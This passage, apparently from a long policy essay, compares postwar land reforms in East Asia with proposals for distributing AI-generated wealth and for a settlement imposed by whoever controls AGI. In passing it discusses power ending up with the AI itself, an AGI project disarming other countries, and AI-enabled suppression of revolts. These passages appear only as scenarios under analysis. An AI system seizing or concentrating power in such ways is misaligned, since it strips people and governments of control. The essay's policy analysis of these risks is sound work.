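| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Country B's bargaining position collapses long before Country A is certain to win. The model leaves out governments that want supremacy for its own sake, and these might refuse to settle even at 50 percent odds.

A reader's comment on the article objects that powerful countries often break agreements once they no longer need them. MacAskill's answer would be a treaty that AI enforces. Both countries would build all their military and police AIs to obey it, and each would inspect the other's AIs to make sure. But the countries would need reliable ways to read an AI's goals before either one had pulled ahead. Forethought also worries that people would sign away too much before they understood the terms, and suggests capping how much of their future resources they could stake.

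### Who would own the machines

A settlement also has to decide who owns what. If machines do most of the work, most income will go to the owners of machines, and people who live on wages could be left with nothing. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI rank the main proposals by how much control each would give people over capital, meaning the companies and equipment that produce the income.

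| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | A vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| State wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | The same vote, plus the state's power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Their own shareholder votes, and dividends wherever the company moves |
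| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines of their own | The power to direct the machines, shut them down or even destroy them |

The ranking is rough, because a democratic state that used its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as millions of scattered small shareholders.

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on charity, but companies do plan some charitable giving. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs, but those groups would have no claim on the fund because Anthropic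 owns it.

The kill switch would give people a threat like the one workers have when they can strike. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, possibly because factories needed literate workers, who could organise and refuse to work. If nobody needs people's labour, they lose that threat, and a government or a few owners could stop paying a basic income without suffering for it. Trammell and Ho mention the switch mainly to show how far control could go, since putting destruction mechanisms into vital infrastructure would be extremely dangerous.

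They also think the worry behind it may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose work the market hardly values, especially the elderly. This is some comfort, but most adults in those countries still work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves, so these payments can't show what would happen once almost nobody's work was needed.

### Ownership now or cash later

Huang, of Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments should spread ownership and skills before AI wealth becomes concentrated. Their suggestions include public computing power, training, and giving truck drivers shares in the companies that replace them. They warn that by the time people need a basic income, the owners may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would pay for it. They have the same doubt about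 the "Windfall Clause", a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits.

The best historical example for these proposals is Norway, which taxes oil at 78 percent and puts the money into a state fund. Norway's experience shows that a determined government can tax a very rich industry for decades. But the example partly counts against the proposals, because Norway set its rules early and an oil field can't move abroad.

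The CSIS essay makes a similar case for an "AI Homestead", named after the American law that gave settlers 270 million acres of public land, at the expense of native peoples. Because the American government does not own the data centres as it did that land, the essay proposes that companies give some of their computing power to local communities in return for federal permits and support.

Trammell and Ho question whether the state needs to hand out capital. It could pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted security, just as it can give poor people money instead of food. They offer three possible reasons to hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a powerful few, so each buyer would pay for a benefit that mostly went to others. And a state fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

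Building up capital from a basic income would also be slow. Someone who saved a tenth of the income every year and earned 5 percent on it would need about 49 years before the returns matched the income. At 15 percent, which is conceivable in an AI boom, it would take about 17 years. The payments would have to continue throughout. Recipients could also buy only what owners were willing to sell, and Anthropic's public shares do not give buyers the power to outvote its founders.

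### South Korea's AI dividend

South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips, is already arguing about how to share the money from AI. Late on 11 May 2026 the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested on Facebook that the country discuss a "national dividend" funded by any excess tax revenue from the AI boom. The next day the main share index fell by as much as 5.1 percent. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) linked the swings to investors' confusion about what he was proposing.

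The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* casts doubt on whether the post caused the fall. The post had been public overnight, yet the market opened higher and did not start falling until about 10 a.m. The president's office called the post a personal opinion, and the opposition leader compared the idea to communism. In the Taipei Times, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke defended the idea as less costly than a popular revolt and pointed out that OpenAI itself had called for a public wealth fund in April.

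In August the government announced a different plan, a state fund that would invest the extra tax revenue in AI, energy, education and help for young people (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom*, 2026).

The idea of a dividend returned in December, after household incomes had fallen 2.1 percent in real terms over a year. The ruling party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, called for a "K-Bonus" from the extra revenue. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) cites analysts who estimate that the payment could be about 150,000 won ($114) per person. It would be closer to a one-off basic income than to ownership, since nobody would receive shares in the chipmakers. One fiscal researcher says even this would need a supplementary budget, because the fund's rules let the government adjust spending only on existing programmes.

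## Whether the land reforms are a precedent for a settlement imposed with AI

Several writers have compared control of AI with the ownership of land. Labourdette (2026), in *The Land We Cultivate*, recalls that medieval law divided rights to a field between the lord, who had final authority over it, and the family that farmed it, which often had a hereditary right to do so. People who rent AI by the month have a weaker right, because the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. Vipra, in *AI automation is enclosure*, likens AI companies to the landowners who enclosed common land, and argues that the people they displace have a right to a basic income funded by a tax on data.

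Land reform comes up much less often. *Land to the Landless* draws a lesson from East Asia, but about social media and monopolies. It notes that big technology companies now warn of lost productivity and investment, as opponents of land reform once did. A reader's comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* lists land reform among the ways old elites lost power as their countries industrialised. Nobody seems to have asked in print whether the postwar reforms are a precedent for a settlement imposed with AI, so the comparison that follows is an original inference from the history that no critic has yet tested.

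### The case for the precedent

Japanese governments had been trying to turn tenants into owners since 1920, with little success for most of that time. The occupation did it in about four years, cutting the tenancy share from 46 percent to around 10 with little bloodshed. No landlord class has returned in the seven decades since the occupation ended.

The landlords also remained full citizens. They kept the vote and usually about one chō of rented land. The head of one of Aomori's largest landowning families became the prefecture's governor while the reform was under way. An AI settlement on this model would leave today's owners free and fairly comfortable but would end their control over what everyone else needs to live.

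The land reforms also have an economic parallel with AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once AI can do most work and reliably serves human purposes, growth will depend on the physical equipment AI needs, such as computing hardware and robots. The share of all income going to the owners of that equipment would gradually rise towards 100 percent, so only policies that redistribute the equipment or the income from it would do much to reduce inequality. Land had a similar role in prewar rice villages, where competition for parcels drove up rents. Transferring the fields addressed the source of the inequality, and transferring ownership of the equipment might do the same.

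Ordinary politics may also be too slow. Kerala took twelve years to go from an election victory to a decisive land law, and AI could change who holds power much faster. *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that power could by default end up with a few companies or with the AI itself, though the essay doesn't consider this inevitable. If that is right, a group that could impose a fair settlement but held back would be leaving the decision to whoever came next, rather than leaving people free. MacArthur's headquarters used nearly unlimited power to make millions of people less dependent on others, and then gave that power up. Whoever first controls AGI could try to do the same.

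### An unusual occupier

Outside powers have often used their control of land to take it from the weak, as Japan did to small claimants in Korea and the United States did to native peoples. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks the closest precedent for a badly managed AI transition is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, many of which lost the ability to sustain their own economies and customs.

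The occupation of Japan shows that an outside power can spread land ownership widely, but it does not show that outside powers usually do so. Its value as a precedent depends on whether the conditions that led the Americans to redistribute land would still hold for people in control of AGI.

The reforms' death toll also looks low only if one leaves out the killing that came before them. About three million Japanese had died in the war that gave MacArthur his authority. In Taiwan, KMT troops had killed thousands of people two years before the rent cap. Forethought's scenario, in which an AGI project disarms other countries without bloodshed, would be better than both if it were possible. But nobody has ever gained that kind of power peacefully, so there is no historical evidence of how a ruler who did would behave.

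### Giving away other people's land

MacArthur's officers owned no rice fields in Japan, so they lost no property in the reform. *Land to the Landless* observes that American planners would never have considered such a policy at home. A company or government that controlled AGI would be like an occupier that also owned the land, because the most valuable thing it could share would be its own.

Taiwan gives a rough idea of how a government responds when asked to give up its own land. The KMT took 56 percent of the private land that landlords were renting out, nearly all of it within a year. By 1958 it had sold only about 40 percent of the land it had inherited from the Japanese, and it had needed American pressure to include the sugar company's fields. The comparison is a little unfair, since the sugar company farmed much of its land itself, so those fields had no tenants to buy them. The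 US military government in Korea did sell almost all its farmland, but it had collected rent on that land for about two years first, and it was about to hand over to a Korean government anyway.

AI companies have also made promises. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes OpenAI's original structure, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their money and gave anything beyond that to a non-profit. According to the essay, this is about as responsible as an AI company can be. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to change the arrangement, and one investor told reporters that backers hoped the cap would be removed. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about a quarter of them.

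Anthropic's leaders discussed the problem in the company's first year. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes an internal memo from 2021 warning that "large, centralized actors" were concentrating the profits from AI trained on other people's work while making that work obsolete. The memo set out a way to pay those people. Anthropic's later pledge of 5 percent of its shares to a public fund is a real transfer, but it would leave the other 95 percent with private owners.

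The best reply is that a government could act as the occupier, with the companies as the landlords, if it acted while it was still stronger than they were. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes this as quite likely. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today, when the economy depends on private investment, might not oppose taxing immortal billionaires who no longer contribute to it.

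This works inside one country. If a government or coalition controls the AGI, the conflict of interest reappears on a larger scale, because whoever controls the AGI would have to share their own advantage with countries that have no vote in the matter. The land reforms are poor evidence that they would share it.

### A ruler who needs no farmers

The KMT needed the villages' support against the Communists, and the Americans wanted to keep Japanese farmers from backing another military government, but a ruler with superintelligence might not need anybody's support.

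Carvalho argues that European elites shared power partly because they feared riots, and that even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. AGI could remove this dependence and make revolts easier to prevent. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems help suppress it.

Taxing the owners could become harder too. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and pay cleaners, and the state collects tax at several points. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to build robots that farm its land and clean its house. The family would live as well as before but would no longer buy or sell anything the state could tax.

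This changes a selfish ruler's reasons to share. Suppose, for example, that the ruler can keep everyone content by giving up 10 percent of the economy's output, and that refusing carries a 20 percent chance of a revolt in which the ruler loses everything.

| Situation | Cost of sharing | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler depends on workers | 10% | 20% |
| AI cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 1% | 10% | 1% |
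| The economy also grows a hundredfold | 0.1% | 1% |

AI first removes the ruler's reason to share and then, if growth is fast enough, restores it, because providing the same standard of living now takes a hundredth of the share of total output it once did. So people might be quite well off under a ruler who cared nothing for them. But the result in the last row depends on people staying content with their old living standard while the ruler becomes vastly richer. It also gives the ruler a reason to hand out income, but not ownership. Ownership gave Japan's tenants something more valuable than a lower rent, because they no longer had to fear their landlords.

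A ruler might also share out of conviction. *The greatest good for the greatest number* argues that American policymakers saw equal landownership as a goal in itself, because they shared Thomas Jefferson's ideal of a nation of independent small farmers. This fits the language of MacArthur's December 1945 order. But the same Americans dropped land reform in the Philippines once it became awkward and the army was winning. Their belief in small farms seems to have been sincere, but it prevailed mainly where they had to give up little. That is still somewhat encouraging, because a ruler with superintelligence might have to give up very little to share.

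Trammell and Ho describe another way that sharing could continue without pressure from below. The owners of the robots might value each other's cooperation and agree to cooperate only with owners who pay something to the rest of the population. Such a custom could last a long time, but the owners could end it whenever they renegotiated among themselves.

AI companies still need other people. Data centres require land, water, electricity and political consent, and CSIS reports that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025. Communities can therefore bargain with the companies, much as South Korea's tenants could offer votes in 1948. This bargaining power may not last, which is probably the best argument for settling ownership early.

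### Fields and machines

A Japanese tenant who became an owner usually kept farming the fields he had worked for years. He lived beside them and could bring in a harvest without help from the state. A later government could have undone the reform only by removing millions of families and finding other people to farm the land. An AI dividend would be easier to undo, because whoever ran the system could just stop paying it. Someone with a legal share in a distant data centre could not operate the machines and might not be able to tell whether they were running.

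Possession mattered less than this suggests. North Korea's farmers also lived beside their fields and knew how to work them, but they still lost the land. Meanwhile, many people today live on pensions and shares in companies they have never visited, because courts enforce their claims. Possession made the land harder to take back, but it was a serious obstacle only for a government that cared about its farmers' votes or harvests, and a ruler with robots would need neither.

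Labourdette's answer is for people to own some of the machines. A computer the size of a thick book costs about $4,000 and can already run offline AI models with around a hundred billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Few people can install or repair such a system, and Labourdette admits that a machine its owner can't maintain only replaces one kind of dependence with another. Labourdette therefore suggests following the example of French farmers, who from 1945 formed cooperatives to buy tractors that none of them could afford alone and taught each other to maintain them. A village or a public library could share a server in the same way.

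This would protect people's access to AI better than it would protect their income. A library's server would compete with the largest data centres in the world, and its chips would still come from a handful of factories. The new owners in Japan were in a much better position, because half a hectare of paddy grew about as much rice no matter who owned it.

### Rules that never expire

The occupation of Japan ended in 1952, and the Diet could then change the rules, which it slowly did.

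Suppose instead that an AI had enforced the Agricultural Land Act of 1952 exactly as written. A farmer of 80 who had received land in the reform could not have leased it to his neighbour, except for a temporary reason such as illness. Nor could the neighbour have bought it if his own farm had already reached the ceiling. Many more fields would have grown over with weeds, even though the law was intended to keep land in the hands of farmers. The rule was good in 1946, when landlords were the problem, but it became bad because farmers got old and their children moved away, which the drafters could hardly have been expected to plan for.

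Laws also change because lawmakers die and their successors want other things. Forethought points out that AGI could remove this natural limit. A ruler might live indefinitely as a digital mind, or choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who could have used such technology to fill the government, police and army with copies of himself.

But a settlement that is too easy to reverse is also dangerous. Guatemala began redistributing land in 1952, but after a CIA-backed coup two years later, the new government gave the United Fruit Company its estates back. Chile's land reform did not survive the coup of 1973. An enforcer that nobody could overthrow would have protected the new owners in both countries, and it could also have protected North Korea's farmers from their own government.

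An AI constitution could include a procedure for amending it, but its drafters would also have to decide who could use the procedure, and that choice may become as outdated as any other. Forethought concedes that the fixed voting weights it proposes for an AGI coalition could become very disproportionate over time. Fixed numbers can become outdated quickly, as Japan's frozen land prices did.

### What the giver can take back

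By 1958 North Korea's farmers had lost the land they received in 1946, while the new owners in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still had theirs.

A gift of property can be safe without democracy, as it was in Taiwan. The KMT ruled under martial law until 1987, and farmers could no more vote it out than North Korean farmers could remove Kim Il-sung. They kept their land mainly because the KMT still wanted them to have it. Private farms were its answer to communism, and it relied on the villages for support. North Korea's leaders thought that private farms stood in the way of socialism and industry. Farmers in both places depended on what their rulers wanted, and Taiwan's farmers were secure because the KMT's interests stayed the same for decades.

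Soviet troops left North Korea in 1948, and Korean leaders collectivised the land years later, so the case doesn't show that outside powers can't be trusted. Whether the settlement lasted depended less on the intentions of the power that imposed it than on the kind of government that power left behind.

Some proposals for AI would put everyone in the northern farmers' position. *In defense of ASI socialism* suggests that the state take long-term control of all capital just before superintelligence arrives, then hand it to the superintelligence under a constitution that requires equal distribution. The author does not want this future but prefers it to one in which a few rich people own galaxies, and compares humans in it to gorillas in a zoo, which survive because people feed them. Like the members of a northern cooperative, people would receive a share of the economy's output but own nothing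 they could fall back on.

A defender could say that Kim Il-sung changed his policy, while a superintelligence built to follow a constitution would not. The distinction is fair, but the proposal then depends on solving the alignment problem and writing the right constitution at the first attempt. If either went wrong, people would have no means of their own to resist.

### Whether good results are enough

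No one asked Japan's landlords to consent to the reform, or had asked its tenants to consent to the system it replaced. The Diet that debated the first land bill was elected during the war, in a vote that excluded women and was won mostly by candidates the government had recommended. Overruling that Diet was less undemocratic than it sounds, so the Japanese case can't show that overruling a freely elected parliament would be acceptable.

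The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept. A reasonable landlord could perhaps have accepted losing his land, since the landholding system had kept his neighbours poor. It is much harder to believe he could have accepted being paid a few kilograms of rice for a field, and four of the fifteen judges in the 1953 case thought the constitution entitled owners to more. The good results of transferring the land do not excuse the price, because whether to transfer it and how much to pay were separate questions.

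After 1952 the Japanese were free to reverse the reform and chose to keep it, which is some evidence in its favor. But people who had gained land outnumbered those who had lost it by more than two to one. Chiang and colleagues also find that receiving land made people somewhat more likely to support the governing parties, so the settlement helped create its own supporters.

With AGI, people's approval of a settlement might not be evidence in its favor. Forethought thinks a future dictator would probably not need to frighten people into obedience, because the dictator could design a population that sincerely approved of the regime. A better test is whether people could have rejected the settlement at a time when whoever imposed it did not control people's beliefs. Japan passes this test reasonably well, but North Korea fails it, as would any society whose ruler had chosen its citizens' values.

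People also need to be able to assess the reasons they are given. Japanese officials defended the price of a paddy field with a few lines of arithmetic, which judges could check and some rejected. A superintelligence might have excellent reasons that no human could follow. Its subjects would then have to accept the settlement on trust, even if it was a good one.

Carvalho suggests a more promising basis for consent. Nobody would choose a future ruled by a tiny elite without knowing whether they would belong to it. Most people still don't know how they will fare, so they could agree now to rules that the eventual winners would reject later. Japan's landlords could not have consented to land reform on this basis, because by 1945 everyone knew who owned the land.

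### How much local authorship matters

It helped that Japanese officials drafted both land bills, because they knew how to run the programme and because the Supreme Court could later treat the reform as a continuation of Japanese policy since 1938.

The constitution of 1947 had much less Japanese input. The Americans rejected the draft by Jōji Matsumoto, who headed the drafting committee, and wrote their own in about a week. *The American Constitution of Japan* (Pokluda, 2025) nevertheless describes the constitution as the joint work of MacArthur's officers and Japanese leaders such as Yoshida and Matsumoto. Japan then kept it for decades without changing a word, so a settlement can last even when foreigners wrote most of it.

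Local authorship is not enough either. The Philippine Congress attacked Hardie's plan as foreign interference and then gutted a bill that Filipinos had written. Taiwan's government ignored most of what the provincial assembly asked for, and its reform still lasted, but the families who lost land resented it for generations. Local authorship seems to have less effect on whether a settlement survives than on how well it works and how bitter its losers are.

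Local authors would be hard to find for an AI settlement that covered the whole world. MacArthur could call on a Japanese ministry that had worked on land reform for decades. No such body exists for the world, and rules drafted by a few democracies would still be foreign to most of the people living under them.

### Four design features

The land reforms offer the strongest evidence for including a power to amend the settlement. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all loosened their rules on renting farmland after the old landlords were gone and the rules had started to cause harm. But powerful people can also use amendments to benefit themselves, as OpenAI's investors did when they escaped the cap on their returns. A sensible compromise would make people's basic share very hard to take away and the rules on how they use it easy to change. South Korea did nearly the opposite when it wrote a ban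 on tenancy into its constitution, and it has been making exceptions since 1980.

There is moderately good evidence for direct ownership. Owners in all three countries kept their land for as long as they wanted it, and in Japan they were strong enough to defeat the government's plans for a green belt. North Korea is the warning that a title is worth little when the state can cancel it. The reforms also suggest three details that plans for sharing AI wealth would need to get right:

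- **Resale.** Most Korean landlords soon sold their land bonds to brokers at a large discount. People who received AI shares during a wave of job losses might do the same, and the shares would soon belong to the rich again. Taiwan restricted resale for ten years, which gave new owners time to get established.
- **Control.** A shareholder can own a great deal and decide nothing. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51 percent of a company, which buys 51 percent of ten others, which each do the same again. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion with a claim to only 30 percent of their profits.
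- **Latecomers.** The land went to whoever was already renting it, so most hired labourers got nothing. A single distribution of AI shares would do the same to people born afterwards. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* imagines investments growing a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested $25,000 at the start would have $25 million by the end of it, and a child born the next year could never catch up.

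The evidence for local committees is mixed. Japan's committees worked well where tenants were bold and badly where landlords intimidated them, and by Shin's account local magnates dominated the Korean ones. North Korea's committees carried out what the party had already decided. Committees were useful in Japan partly because villagers knew who farmed each plot, but an AI might have better information of this kind than any neighbour, so the main purpose of committees in an AI settlement would be to let people object. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did, to protect ordinary citizens from a narrow elite. Selection by lot might also have helped in Japan, where honest but poor farmers declined to stand for unpaid seats.

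The land reforms give the least support to a fixed end date, because none of the powers behind them had one. The occupation of Japan ended when the Allies signed a peace treaty, and the KMT kept martial law for 38 years. Forethought's reason for wanting a date is still good. Designing a world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with AGI to help them. Intelsat, the satellite organisation Forethought uses as its model, kept its promise to renegotiate. The United States started with more than 60 percent of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964 and accepted a limit of 40 percent in the permanent one that took effect in 1973. But the United States had a reason to keep its partners satisfied, because a satellite network is of little use without other countries to communicate with. A coalition with superintelligence might have no such reason when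 its end date arrived.
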